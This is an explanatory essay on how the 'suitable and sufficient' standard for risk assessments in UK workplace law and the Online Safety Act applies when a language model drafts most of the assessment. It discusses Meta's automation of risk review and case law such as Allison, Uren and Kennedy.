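# What makes a risk assessment adequate when a language model wrote most of it

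## Risk assessment duties and the arrival of machine drafting

In a risk assessment, an organisation examines what could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm is, and what to do about it. Employers in the United Kingdom must carry one out for their workplaces. Online platforms have similar duties under two newer laws, the UK's Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act. Legislators framed these duties with human assessors in mind. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft a growing share of these assessments, and it is not obvious how to apply tests of adequacy that assume a human author.

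Legislators rely on risk assessments because they cannot write a rule for every ladder, chemical and recommendation algorithm. The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, from which most British workplace safety law derives, sets objectives and leaves the method to the employer. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that those who create risks are best placed to manage them. The employer therefore has to work out what could go wrong before choosing precautions, and an inspector later needs a way to see how it chose them.

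One case illustrates the terms hazard, risk and control. Wirral Council, in north-west England, was fined £6,000 after a worker fell from a collapsing stepladder, breaking ribs and a collarbone. According to the summary that accompanies HSE's *Manufacturer fined after worker suffers life-changing injuries in conveyor incident*, ladders in poor condition stood outside where employees could take them, and the employees had not been trained to tell a safe ladder from an unsafe one. The worn ladder is a hazard, something that could cause harm. The risk combines how likely someone is to fall from it with how severe the injury would be. A control removes or reduces the risk, such as scrapping the ladder, storing its replacement indoors or teaching staff to check it before they climb.

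People use "risk assessment" loosely for the thinking, the paperwork and the precautions, but these don't always happen together. The thinking happens when someone who knows the site looks at the ladders, asks who climbs them and judges how bad a fall would be. The paperwork records that person's conclusions, and the precaution is a new ladder. A caretaker can throw out a bad ladder without writing anything down, and a council can have a thorough ladder assessment on file while the ladders rot. HSE's investigators also treat assessment and action separately. HSE's *Weekly Digest* (2026) lists poor risk assessments, inadequate equipment and a lack of training as distinct failings by a police force that was fined £85,800 after a passing car hit an officer managing traffic on a bend.

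A detailed, site-specific risk assessment used to take hours of careful work to write, so its existence was some evidence that somebody had thought about the risks. Templates and copying had already weakened that inference. A language model weakens it much further, because it can produce a long, fluent record in a minute or so, whether or not anyone has inspected the site.

### How a model produces a draft

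A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. When a user asks for a risk assessment for changing light bulbs in a school hall, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software selects one, appends it and repeats the computation until the document is complete. Such documents are common online, so the draft usually has the right headings and the standard hazards. The model's only information about this particular hall is what the user typed, any files or photographs the user attached, and whatever it can look up.

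How much of an assessment comes from the model varies a great deal, and the word "AI-generated" hides the variation.

| Degree of machine authorship | What the model does | What people still do | The stepladder case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying | Rewrites text that a person composed | Find the hazards, rate them, choose the controls | Turns a supervisor's notes on the ladders into clean prose |
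| Filling a template | Puts facts from forms and files under set headings | Supply the facts and make the judgements | Enters each ladder's age, location and last inspection date |
| Proposing hazards and ratings | Produces the list of hazards, the scores and the suggested controls | Check, correct and add | Lists "fall from height", scores it and recommends monthly inspection |
| Running the process as an agent | Works through many steps with little supervision, from gathering records to filing the result | Set the task and perhaps approve the outcome | Reads the accident book, rates every ladder, orders replacements and books the next review |

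A machine-drafted risk assessment is one in which a language model supplied most of the text, and often most of the hazards and ratings. This excludes assessments that a model only tidied, although tidying can also alter a judgement, as when "the hinge is going" becomes "the hinge shows minor wear". The change is greater when the model proposes hazards and ratings, because its output then replaces some of the thinking as well as the writing.

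### Meta's plan and the letter to Ofcom

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate much of its internal risk review. The plan covered up to 90% of the privacy and societal risk assessments that people had previously done (Fortune, 2025). Product teams would fill in questionnaires, and an automated system would assess the risks from their answers (The Decoder, *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*). Meta said that it would automate only "low risks", that people would still handle complex cases, and that products in the EU would keep a separate review process. The EU exception does not appear to cover the United Kingdom.

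On 6 June 2025, 24 organisations and experts wrote to Melanie Dawes, chief executive of Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act. They included the children's charity NSPCC, the Internet Watch Foundation and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta lead for integrity and care. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, coordinated the letter, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025). The signatories asked Ofcom to state publicly that an assessment "wholly or predominantly produced through automation" would not normally count as "suitable and sufficient", the Act's standard for an adequate assessment. The word "normally" means the statement would set a presumption against such documents, which a platform could presumably try to rebut.

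The signatories' second complaint would apply even if people wrote every assessment themselves. They wrote that, under the process described in Meta's documents, product teams would no longer have to submit assessments to dedicated risk teams, and the job would fall to the product teams and engineers. They quoted Meta's former director of responsible innovation, who had pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. The signatories also argued that the change in process might itself need a risk assessment, since the Act lists governance among the factors a platform must consider.

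NPR's report concerned internal reviews of new products and updates, but the signatories applied it to the assessments the Act requires, which cover illegal content and risks to children on a service as a whole. This is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a company's habits in product review are likely to shape its statutory assessments. The signatories also wrote that Meta intended to produce 90% of its assessments through AI, whereas the figure in the press reports was "up to" 90%.

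Their public statements also contain two different tests. The letter's test is how much of the document a machine produced. In Molly Rose Foundation's *Charities speak out against Meta’s plans to automate risk assessments*, the charity's chief executive, Andy Burrows, asked instead for "expert human oversight". If a model drafted almost all of an assessment and a specialist then spent a week scrutinising and correcting it, the assessment would probably fail the letter's test and pass Burrows's.

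Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* that both Ofcom and Meta had responded by 9 June. Ofcom said that it was reviewing the concerns and that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved a risk assessment must sign it. It neither accepted nor rejected the presumption that the signatories wanted, and it did not say how much of the text those staff had to have written. Meta denied that it was using AI to make decisions about risk. That denial could be true even if a model wrote nearly everything on which people based their decisions. It is also hard to reconcile with the automation of "low risks". If software clears a product without a person looking at it, then classifying that product as low-risk was a decision about risk, made by either a person or a machine.

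No formal reply from Ofcom to the letter appears to be public, although the regulator has since reviewed platforms' risk assessment records more generally. Molly Rose Foundation (2025) wrote to Ofcom again in September about Meta's assessments, this time over guidelines for the company's AI chatbots, which a Meta spokesperson had conceded were a "mistake". The guidelines had apparently stayed in force for several weeks after 24 July, the deadline for Meta's "suitable and sufficient" assessments. The charity complained about what Meta had failed to catch and did not mention who or what had drafted the assessments.

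### The case for automating

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that they affected more than 100 people in privacy and risk teams, and quotes Protti's memo on the move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process.

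Meta later gave a fuller public account in a company blog post, which PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* dates to 31 March 2026. In the post, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026) wrote that AI was now part of the core of the company's review programme, where it identifies relevant legal requirements, prefills documents and catches potential problems during development. By Meta's description, the system does more than fill in templates, because catching potential problems involves proposing hazards.

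Protti argues first from speed and accuracy. Speed helps safety when it allows an earlier check, because engineers can change a design far more easily in its first week than just before launch. The signatories of the 2025 letter saw a different motive, and cited current and former employees who said that Meta mainly wanted to release features faster. Earlier checks can improve safety even if that was the main motive. The adequacy of an assessment depends on whether the tool reduced the time spent typing or the time spent thinking about the risks.

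Protti's other main claim is that a single system can apply the same standard to every product, whereas human reviewers differ from one another and from one day to the next. But the system can also repeat the same omission in every document, while twenty reviewers would have missed different things. Consistency therefore helps only as far as the shared standard is sound, and someone has to test that standard separately.

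The most attractive argument for automating routine work is that it frees experts for hard cases, but this depends on identifying the hard cases correctly. Where the system works from a product team's questionnaire, a team that has not noticed a hazard will not mention it, and the case will look routine. An employer can also use the saved time to cut jobs. In a memo quoted by Social Media Today, Protti told staff that Meta no longer needed "as many roles in some areas". This shows that Meta used part of the saved time to reduce headcount, though it does not establish that specialists on difficult cases left.

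EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that arise from the interplay of technology and society, because that work draws on legal, ethical, privacy and security expertise together. This general claim about what models can do needs evidence for each task, and models have improved quickly since Meta's plan came to light. EPIC's argument that AI cannot overcome flaws in Meta's own policies is stronger, because a system that correctly applies a bad policy will approve bad products.

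### What workplace regulators have said

HSE's published position on AI is mostly about assessing the risks of AI itself, such as those of a driverless forklift in a warehouse. The regulator says that safety law applies whatever the technology, and that an employer must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work and put controls in place, including against cyber attack. It does not say whether an employer may use a chatbot to write the forklift assessment. Arguably, if a firm relies on a model to find its hazards, the drafting tool is itself a use of AI that affects safety, because a missed hazard can injure someone. HSE has not said so explicitly. For 2026/27 it plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI, and research in major-hazard industries into cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a tool.

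HSE knows that firms use models this way. Harrison's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors?* summarises HSE's research report of May 2025, which identified over 250 current and potential uses of AI, including generative risk-assessment tools. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes the research in more detail. The researchers combined examples from HSE staff with an anonymous survey, run mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024. They removed 47 of the 294 entries as duplicates, complaints about AI or wish lists, which left 247 uses across 14 sectors. Generating health and safety documents was the largest specific category, at 25.1%.

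That figure is a quarter of reported uses, not a quarter of firms, and the category covers procedures and policies as well as risk assessments. Software sorted the entries by comparing each description with a definition of each category, and it chose the right label for about 87% of a sample of 100 entries. The respondents were self-selected, and Chambers and colleagues warn that this group is not statistically representative of industry.

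In one entry in their database, a firm reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, generated its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. The assurance field, which records how the firm established that the system was reliable, reads "N/A". The firm did say that managers rigorously analysed the documents and that it kept the model away from high-risk operations, a division of labour much like the one Meta described. Chambers and colleagues, writing in their own names and not setting HSE policy, thought the spread of such drafting raised questions about quality, accuracy and accountability. They worried in particular that relying on AI for basic tasks could erode the expertise that genuine risk assessment needs.

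More recent surveys differ on how common AI is in safety work. British Safety Council's *From tinkering to trust* cites a 2026 poll by Wolters Kluwer and the US National Safety Council, in which 82% of safety leaders said they used AI in some form. Health & Safety Matters' *AI over-reliance risk grows, warn safety experts* (2026) reports a UK survey by the training company Astutis, in which only one in ten safety professionals said they actively used AI and another 29% were at the pilot stage. Using AI "in some form" is a far looser test than "actively" using it, and the two surveys had different groups of respondents. Neither figure measures the share of risk assessments that models now draft, so that share remains unknown.

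WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, has been more direct than HSE. In September 2026 it published an advisory about AI-generated safety documents it had seen, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026). Some of the documents cited other provinces' legislation or US standards, and some left out hazards specific to the workplace. WorkSafeNB told employers to verify every draft before using it, and said that using AI "does not replace your duty to exercise due diligence". It did not forbid AI drafting or limit how much of the text AI could write.

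## What UK workplace safety law means by suitable and sufficient

Regulation 3 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* requires every employer in Great Britain to make a "suitable and sufficient assessment" of the risks its employees face at work and the risks its business creates for other people. The purpose of the assessment is to identify the measures the employer needs to take to comply with safety law. A machine-drafted document that lists thirty possible precautions without settling which ones this employer needs does not fully achieve that purpose.

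The employer must review the assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid or if the work has changed significantly, and must make any changes the review shows are needed. The duty to keep a written record is narrower. It applies only to employers with five or more employees, and the record need cover only the significant findings and any group of employees especially at risk. A café with four staff must still assess its risks, but it doesn't have to write the assessment down. If its owner asks a chatbot for a ten-page assessment and files it unread, the café still lacks the assessment the law requires.

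Regulation 7 requires most employers to appoint one or more competent people to help them comply with safety law. A person is competent if they have "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to help properly. The employer must give these people enough time and resources for the size of the business and its risks. An employer that has a competent employee must appoint that person rather than an outside consultant. Sole traders and partners who employ staff don't have to appoint anyone if they are competent themselves.

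The Regulations do not define "suitable and sufficient". HSE's leaflets for employers have long said that an assessment should show that the employer made a proper check, asked who might be harmed, dealt with the obvious significant risks, chose reasonable precautions that leave the remaining risk low, and involved the workers or their representatives. A longer HSE booklet, *Management of health and safety at work*, said that following its guidance would normally be enough to comply, and that inspectors might refer to it as an illustration of good practice.

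The check and the involvement of workers are difficult to achieve when a document is written from a prompt, because someone still has to walk round the site, ask the staff and pass on the answers. The leaflets' list is least accurate as a statement of the law where it uses the word "obvious", because the courts have expected employers to find risks that were not obvious.

### Allison and the risks an employer ought to know about

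Latona Allison drove trains on London Underground's Jubilee Line. To keep a train moving, drivers had to twist and push a spring-loaded handle, which they did for four or five hours of a normal eight-hour shift. London Underground knew that the work could strain the arm. It consulted ergonomists, mostly about the seat and armrest, and trained drivers to keep their wrists straight. Two experienced drivers had suggested giving the handle a bevelled end for comfort, but no expert had looked at it. Allison, who was five feet one inch tall with small hands, found it natural to rest her thumb against the bevel, while most male drivers tucked theirs underneath. In early 2003 she developed an inflamed thumb tendon that left her unfit to drive trains.

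A county court judge rejected her claim in 2007. Fidderman recounts in *Employers must base training on risks they ought to foresee* that the judge thought the training adequate because it dealt with the risks London Underground had foreseen, and no driver had reported this injury before. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in February 2008. Lady Justice Smith held that training has to deal with the risks an employer *ought* to know about, and that an employer ought to know whatever a suitable and sufficient assessment would have shown. Employers therefore have a duty to investigate, with professional help where necessary. London Underground's own expert witness, an ergonomist, testified that a specialist who examined the handle would have seen the problem. She would have rated the risk medium, rather than low as the company had, because nobody had told drivers how to hold the handle.

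The decision concerned training, under separate regulations on work equipment, but its reasoning has influenced how regulation 3 is interpreted. The county court judge had decided that the training was adequate and then saw no need to decide whether the risk assessment was. Smith said this "put the cart before the horse". In a passage quoted by Thompsons, the solicitors who acted for Allison, she said that risk assessments should be "a blueprint for action" and described them as an exercise in which the employer examines and evaluates all the risks in its operations and takes steps to remove or minimise them.

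The duty to investigate has a limit. Allison's lawyers argued for liability without fault, but the court rejected this and held that an employer is not liable for a risk that it could not have discovered with all due care. Smith set this limit with the help of an earlier case about a latex allergy, *Dugmore v Swansea NHS Trust*. Nothing published in the UK at the time warned of the danger, but the hospital trust was liable because it could have found overseas literature that did and supplied vinyl gloves.

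*Dugmore* may matter more now than it did in 2002, because a language model with a search tool can go through foreign journals in minutes. If employers ought to know what a reasonable investigation would have found, easier investigation probably raises the standard, including for firms that still write every assessment by hand. This is an inference from the reasoning, and neither court had to consider it.

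### Uren and the game nobody had looked at

In July 2006 the Royal Air Force held a "Health and Fun" day for staff at one of its bases. One relay game involved climbing into an inflatable pool, about 18 inches deep, to fetch pieces of plastic fruit. Robert Uren, a senior aircraftman, saw people in the first heat go in head first. A Ministry of Defence photographer who filmed that heat told another spectator that someone would get hurt. In the second heat Uren went in head first, hit the bottom and was left tetraplegic.

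Uren sued the Ministry, as his employer, and Corporate Leisure, the company that supplied the pool and supervised the event. Both defendants had assessed the risks. He lost the first trial. The judge thought the risk of injury was very small and weighed it against the social value of the game. In February 2011 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, partly because the judge had not properly explained why he preferred the defence's expert.

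Lady Justice Smith sat on this appeal too, and used it to tell other judges to take risk assessments seriously. The solicitor Simon Allen quotes her in the Law Gazette as saying that the lack of a proper assessment can sometimes "affect or even determine the outcome of the claim". She also warned that templates that score each risk can give a false picture, and that the person filling them in drifts towards showing compliance instead of finding the danger. Her warning is still relevant because language models are very good at filling in such forms.

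At the retrial in 2013, Mr Justice Foskett found both assessments "fatally flawed", according to Keoghs' *Delegating the non delegable* (2013), a law firm's note on the judgment. Neither addressed the possibility that people might go in head first. The Ministry's assessor did not understand how the game worked, made no attempt to find out, and left Corporate Leisure to point out any particular risks. The judge found that a competent assessor would have concluded that the game carried a risk of serious injury that its social value could not justify, according to i-law's *Uren v Corporate Leisure (UK) Ltd [20013] EWHC 353 (QB)*. The remedy was a rule against head-first entry. It would have cost nothing and kept much of the fun, which witnesses said came from watching people scramble over the wet, bouncy sides.

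The Ministry had a document about a pool game, but nobody responsible for the document knew what the players did. An employer who types "inflatable pool relay, corporate fun day" into a chatbot and accepts the result makes much the same mistake. The chatbot may well do better than the Ministry did, since diving into shallow water is a well-known danger, but the employer still won't know whether the draft describes the game they are running.

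### Kennedy and the missing footwear

Miss Kennedy was a home carer for Cordia, a company owned by Glasgow City Council. On the evening of 18 December 2010, she went to visit a terminally ill woman in Glasgow. Snow and ice had covered central Scotland for weeks. The footpath to the house sloped, nobody had gritted it, and fresh snow lay over the ice. Kennedy, who was wearing flat boots with ridged soles, slipped after a few steps and injured her wrist.

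Two assessments covered her work. One, from 2005, noted that carers travelling to clients might slip in bad weather and break bones or injure their heads. It listed the existing precautions as a hazard awareness booklet and advice on appropriate footwear. It used a British Standard scale to rate the severity as "harmful" and the likelihood as "highly unlikely", which made the risk "tolerable" and meant no further controls were necessary. Cordia's own assessment, from July 2010, was similar but did not expressly mention slips in bad weather. Neither considered non-slip attachments for shoes.

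The accident record contradicted the rating. Since 2005, carers had reported an average of four such falls a year, and in 2010 there were 16. Cordia's health and safety manager, who had prepared the 2005 assessment and was responsible for the 2010 one, accepted in court that it was "a dead cert" that somebody would fall. She also accepted that the risk without controls was "substantial", a category in which work should not start until the employer has reduced the risk. Part of the problem may be that "likelihood" is ambiguous, and a score on a form doesn't show whether its author meant the likelihood of one carer falling on one visit, which is low, or of anyone in the workforce falling over a Scottish winter, which is certain to happen.

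The trial judge found Cordia liable, an appeal court in Edinburgh disagreed, and the UK Supreme Court restored the finding. In *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (Reed and Hodge, 2016), the Supreme Court applied the order of precautions that the Regulations take from European law. An employer should avoid a risk if it can. If it can't, measures that protect everyone come before equipment for the individual, and instructions to workers are the last resort. Cordia could not avoid the risk, because the clients needed their visits. But it relied on instructions without considering equipment, and those instructions did not specify what footwear was appropriate.

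Cordia could easily have found the missing control. Kennedy's expert witness, a former factory inspector who had carried out or revised between 50 and 100 risk assessments, showed that attachments had been on sale for years at modest cost. HSE's published advice on anti-slip footwear included finding out what similar businesses used. Royal Mail supplied attachments to staff, as did at least six Scottish councils for their home carers, though two of the six began after 2010. An American study had found 90% fewer falls among elderly people who wore one brand. The expert conceded that different devices suit different conditions, a point the appeal court had emphasised. Reed and Hodge rejected that argument because choosing the right device was the employer's job and Cordia had never looked for one.

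### What the cases require of an assessment

No court has set out a checklist, but taken together the three cases imply four requirements.

An assessment has to cover the foreseeable risks, including those that come to light only on investigation. *Allison* is the main authority, and *Threlfall v Hull City Council* is a more everyday example. A street cleaner badly cut his hand while clearing debris from the garden of a council property. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Court of Appeal criticised the assessment for failing to recognise that the rubbish might hide sharp objects, which ordinary care would not avoid.

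A risk assessment has to fit the work as people actually do it. The Ministry of Defence failed to meet this standard, and so in a way did London Underground, whose training took no account of a driver with small hands. In *Hampshire Police v Taylor*, a case about protective gloves, a police officer wore latex gloves while helping to dismantle a cannabis factory. The Court of Appeal judged the gloves against all the tasks the job might involve, including contact with sharp objects, and not just pulling up plants.

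A suitable and sufficient risk assessment has to consider the available controls in the right order. The employer in *Kennedy* did not meet this requirement, even though it had identified the hazard in general terms.

An assessment also has to be used, or calling it a "blueprint for action" means little. Thompsons' *How team-building days can go wrong* reports that Smith added in *Uren* that an assessment should be an active and living document. This requirement fits less neatly under regulation 3 than the others do. If an employer makes an excellent assessment and then ignores it, the more natural breach is of regulation 5, which requires employers to put into effect arrangements to plan, monitor and review their precautions. Which of the two regulations the employer breached makes no practical difference to the injured worker.

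None of the four requirements concerns who wrote the text. People wrote all the assessments in these cases. In *Kennedy*, the person responsible was a health and safety manager using a recognised standard, but the court still judged the assessment inadequate after comparing its contents with what a proper inquiry would have found. Human authorship is therefore not enough to make an assessment adequate. The cases don't settle whether it is necessary, because they predate language models and no judge had a reason to ask.

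### The argument that authorship matters

The opposing view starts from regulation 7, which requires the employer to appoint a competent *person*. The law firm Ashfords argued in *AI and health and safety* (2023) that AI therefore cannot replace human oversight. On this view, software might help with the knowledge, but it has no training or experience in the relevant sense and cannot stand in for the person.

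As a reading of regulation 7 this is surely right. A firm that dismisses its only safety adviser and relies on a chatbot is in breach, however good the chatbot's drafts are, unless the owner is competent. But the regulation requires the competent person to *assist* the employer, not to write the assessment, and Ashfords accepted that this person may use technology. Ashfords' other points are weaker. It noted that HSE defines competence partly in terms of "thinking" and "awareness", and called these uniquely human qualities, but admitted that HSE probably did not have AI in mind. It also argued that AI can only predict from past situations and a "generic" human. That was a fair description of much AI output in 2023, but whether it is fair today depends largely on how much the model has been told about the workplace.

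Regulation 7 requires employers to give competent persons adequate time and resources. Suppose a company uses a model to produce forty assessments a week and gives its one safety adviser Friday afternoon to check them. Even if the adviser is excellent, the company has probably failed to provide adequate time. The problem arises because the model made drafting so quick and easy.

A better argument that authorship matters comes from Smith, who describes an assessment as an exercise by which *the employer* examines and evaluates its risks. If nobody at the firm examined anything, the firm may not have made an assessment at all. Lord Justice Latham made a similar point earlier in *Sherlock v Chester City Council*, which Allen quotes in the Law Gazette. He said the purpose is to ensure that an apparently obvious risk really is obvious, in the sense that "both parties have appreciated the risk".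 Software that fills in a form does not make the employer or the worker appreciate the risk.

But employers have never had to write their assessments themselves. Most are companies, which can only act through other people, and many have always bought their assessments from consultants. The Ministry could not delegate its duty in *Uren*, but according to Law Gazette's account of the case, an employer may still rely on a contractor's assessment if it can show it satisfied itself that the contractor had been thorough. Keoghs more cautiously advised employers to be slow to rely on the organiser's assessment. On either version, the employer has to know the activity and check the work. Smith's "exercise" therefore requires understanding, and a person can meet that requirement by scrutinising a draft as well as by writing one.

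The hard case is a model-written assessment that happens to be accurate but that no manager reads. Software orders the equipment it recommends, and the workers wear it. A court that took Smith's description literally would say that the employer had examined nothing. The case might never reach a court, because nobody would have been hurt and an inspector would have little to complain about. The duty to review is still a good reason to prefer the literal reading, because a manager who never knew why a risk was rated low will not notice when the reason stops being true.

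Who wrote a risk assessment matters mainly as evidence that somebody thought about the site. When a model wrote the text, the employer needs another way to show this. The workplace cases don't support the stronger presumption that the Molly Rose Foundation and its co-signatories wanted from Ofcom.

### Giving Kennedy's job to a language model

Suppose Cordia's manager had asked a present-day language model in July 2010 for a risk assessment for home carers travelling between clients. With no other information, the model would probably have produced something like the middle column below. The right-hand column shows what the Supreme Court's reasoning suggests the document would have needed.

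| Requirement | A generic draft | A draft that would probably pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseeable risks | "Slips, trips and falls", with bad weather as one cause among several | Falls on snow and ice on the way to clients, with the yearly accident figures and the injuries they could cause |
| Fit to the work | Advice to avoid untreated surfaces and delay travel in severe weather | Recognition that carers must make the visits, often after dark, and cannot choose the path or the time |
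| Available controls | "Wear suitable footwear", perhaps with a list of optional equipment | Attachments compared by cost and evidence, with a check on what other councils issue, before any reliance on advice |
| Use | "Managers to monitor" | A named device, a person who issues it before winter, checks on what carers wear, and a review if falls increase |

The generic draft's travel advice is sensible for a member of the public, who can stay at home or keep to the gritted pavement, but useless for Kennedy, who had to go where her employer sent her. Reed and Hodge made this distinction when they rejected the appeal court's view that she was in the same position as anyone else walking about Glasgow. A model trained on thousands of pages of winter safety advice for the general public will tend to repeat it unless the prompt explains the job.

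A language model might have suggested better controls than Cordia adopted. Advice about anti-slip footwear was public, the products were common, and a current model asked about carers on ice could easily suggest them. If it did, even the generic draft would have contained the one idea whose absence lost Cordia the case. But including footwear in a list of fifteen suggestions would not amount to the consideration the court was looking for. Somebody has to find out whether the footwear works on Glasgow's pavements, then either buy it and make sure the carers wear it, or record a good reason not to.

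The generic draft would most clearly fail on the rating. Without the accident record, a model can only guess at likelihood, and "unlikely" is a natural guess for a fall on any given visit. The draft could pass if the model had that record, which Cordia already had in a spreadsheet. The model could then work out, as Cordia's assessor apparently did not, that there were about four falls every year, with potentially serious injuries. It could also flag the 2010 figure once the falls began to mount, which would have been a strong reason to suspect that the assessment was no longer valid.

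A longer draft would not have fixed any of these problems. Regulation 3 is about the measures this employer needs, and twelve pages of plausible precautions may make it harder for a manager to see that the carers will get only the booklet and the advice.

### What happens when an assessment falls short

Failing to make a suitable and sufficient assessment is a criminal offence even if nobody gets hurt, and the prosecution has to prove the failure. But prosecutors often rely on the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974, such as the duty to ensure employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". Once the prosecution has shown that the employer did not ensure safety, section 40 of the Act requires the employer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

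Section 40 does not apply to the regulation 3 charge itself, because the duty to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment does not include the words "reasonably practicable". But section 40 does make the assessment important defence evidence on the general duties. An employer that rejected a guard rail because it would have blocked a fire exit can point to the page that explains this and to the person who made the decision. If a model wrote "guard rail not reasonably practicable" and no one at the firm can say why, the sentence proves very little.

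Arguing that a risk was not obvious does not help an employer much either. In 2011 the Court of Appeal dismissed appeals by Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia, which had both been convicted under the 1974 Act. Tangerine's case arose from the death of a worker trapped in a machine for making jelly beans. New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) summarised the rulings as requiring employers to look beyond the obvious risks, which is close to the earlier civil law position in *Allison*.

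When Kennedy fell, an employee could sue an employer for the breach of a safety regulation itself, provided that the breach caused the damage. Section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed that right for most later breaches, but employers kept the same duties and could still be prosecuted. Gatehouse Law's *European law directly applied to pre Brexit personal injury claim* describes a call handler at the Student Loans Company who alleged that a defective headset had given him tinnitus in 2014. His employer owed him duties under the work equipment regulations, but he could no longer sue for a breach of them. An injured worker now normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the employer failed to take reasonable care.

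Risk assessments still count in negligence, as they did even when the Management Regulations gave employees no civil claim. Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* reports a case from that time in which a worker hurt by a tool won because a competent employer would have assessed the risk and warned him, though the judge held him half to blame for his loose grip. *Kennedy* then raised the general standard. According to Reed and Hodge, a reasonable employer now assesses its risks before deciding on precautions, and can be negligent if it fails to look for risks that are not obvious. In *Allison*, Smith had treated the duty to investigate as something the regulations added to the ordinary law of negligence. Since *Kennedy*, there is much less difference between an employer's duties under the regulations and in negligence.

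An injured worker has to prove that the employer's failure caused the injury, so UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* is too confident in concluding that workplace claims will succeed where an employer knew or should have known of hazardous conditions and did not control them. Causation was fairly easy to prove under the old regulations on protective equipment, which someone injured today could not normally sue on. Equipment counted as suitable only if it was effective, so a court could normally infer that a worker who would have worn it would have been protected. Negligence has no equivalent rule. Kennedy won under the regulations, and Reed and Hodge doubted that she could have kept her damages in negligence alone, because the trial judge had made no explicit finding on causation.

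Smith had explained in *Uren* that a claimant must show that a proper assessment would probably have led to a precaution, and that the precaution would probably have prevented the injury. The comparison is with the assessment the employer should have made, so it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the defective one. But a model's draft can make the claimant's task easier. If Cordia's files had contained a draft that recommended shoe attachments, and nobody had acted on it, Kennedy would hardly have needed an expert to show that a proper assessment would have identified them.

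## How Ofcom judges platforms' risk assessments

Parliament used the phrase "suitable and sufficient" again in the Online Safety Act 2023, but the Act is more detailed than the workplace regulations about what an assessment must cover. The duties are in Part 3. Section 9 applies to user-to-user services, where people can come across content that other users have posted or sent, such as social networks, messaging apps and many online games. Search engines have a parallel duty.

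Under section 9, a provider must assess who uses its service and how likely they are to encounter illegal content, taking account of its algorithms and how fast content can spread. It must assess how likely people are to use the service to commit certain crimes, and which functions make this easier. It must also consider how severe the harm could be, and whether its business model, governance and safety measures raise or lower the risk. The provider must assess each kind of "priority" illegal content separately.

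Section 11 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* adds a second assessment for services that children are likely to use. This assessment covers content that is harmful to children even where it is legal, such as posts that promote eating disorders. If the provider finds a kind of harmful content that the Act does not name, it must tell Ofcom.

### From a questionnaire to a rating

Ofcom recommends a four-step risk assessment method in its guidance on illegal content, *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026). The provider first works out which risks it has to assess. Ofcom has sorted more than 130 priority offences into 18 kinds, from terrorism to cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images). The provider answers yes-or-no questions about its service, such as whether users can livestream, post anonymously or message each other directly. Each "yes" corresponds to a risk factor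 in Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which are tables that link service features to particular crimes.

In the second step, the provider uses evidence to judge how likely each kind of harm is and how serious it would be, and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. It then chooses safety measures, puts them in place and records them. Finally, it reports the findings to senior managers, monitors whether the measures work and reviews the assessment. Ofcom recommends a review at least once a year. Providers can use another method, but they still have to justify a separate rating for each kind of content.

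If children can use a service, strangers can message them one to one, and the service suggests children's accounts as new contacts, Ofcom would normally expect a high risk rating for grooming, even if the provider has never detected a case. A language model that knows these three facts can easily look up that rating in Ofcom's tables. But Ofcom tells providers not to apply the tables mechanically, and many ratings depend on facts that are not in them.

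Those facts have to come from evidence, which Ofcom divides into two types. Every provider should use "core" evidence, which includes the Risk Profiles, user complaints, data about users, lessons from past incidents and evidence of how well existing controls work. Leaving some of it out may make the assessment unsuitable or insufficient. "Enhanced" evidence includes product tests, moderation results, research, outside audits and consultation with experts or users. Ofcom generally expects it from services with more than 7 million monthly UK users, services with several risk factors for a harm, and any provider that cannot rate its risks confidently without it.

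One of Ofcom's examples concerns a provider with several risk factors for a harm but almost no complaints about it. The provider should gather enhanced evidence until it can explain the mismatch, rather than conclude that the risk is low, because users may not be reporting the harm or may not recognise it. A model could help by sorting a year's complaints, which few companies have the staff to read in full, but it could not make up for a lack of user research.

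The rating also affects how much the provider must spend. Some measures in Ofcom's Codes of Practice apply only to services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm, and a provider that adopts every applicable measure counts as complying with the related safety duties. This gives platforms a commercial reason to rate their risks low. They can do this without a language model, but a model makes it very easy to produce a well-argued case for whatever rating the user requests.

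### Reassessing before a significant change

A provider must carry out a further assessment before it makes a significant change to the service's design or operation. Ofcom gives examples such as adding direct messaging, changing owner or putting a new machine learning model into a recommender system. Very minor or routine changes don't count, but a fairly small change to a large service can. Large platforms change their products constantly, which is probably the best argument for machine drafting under the Act. If each reassessment takes a team several weeks, the company will be tempted to decide that very few changes are significant.

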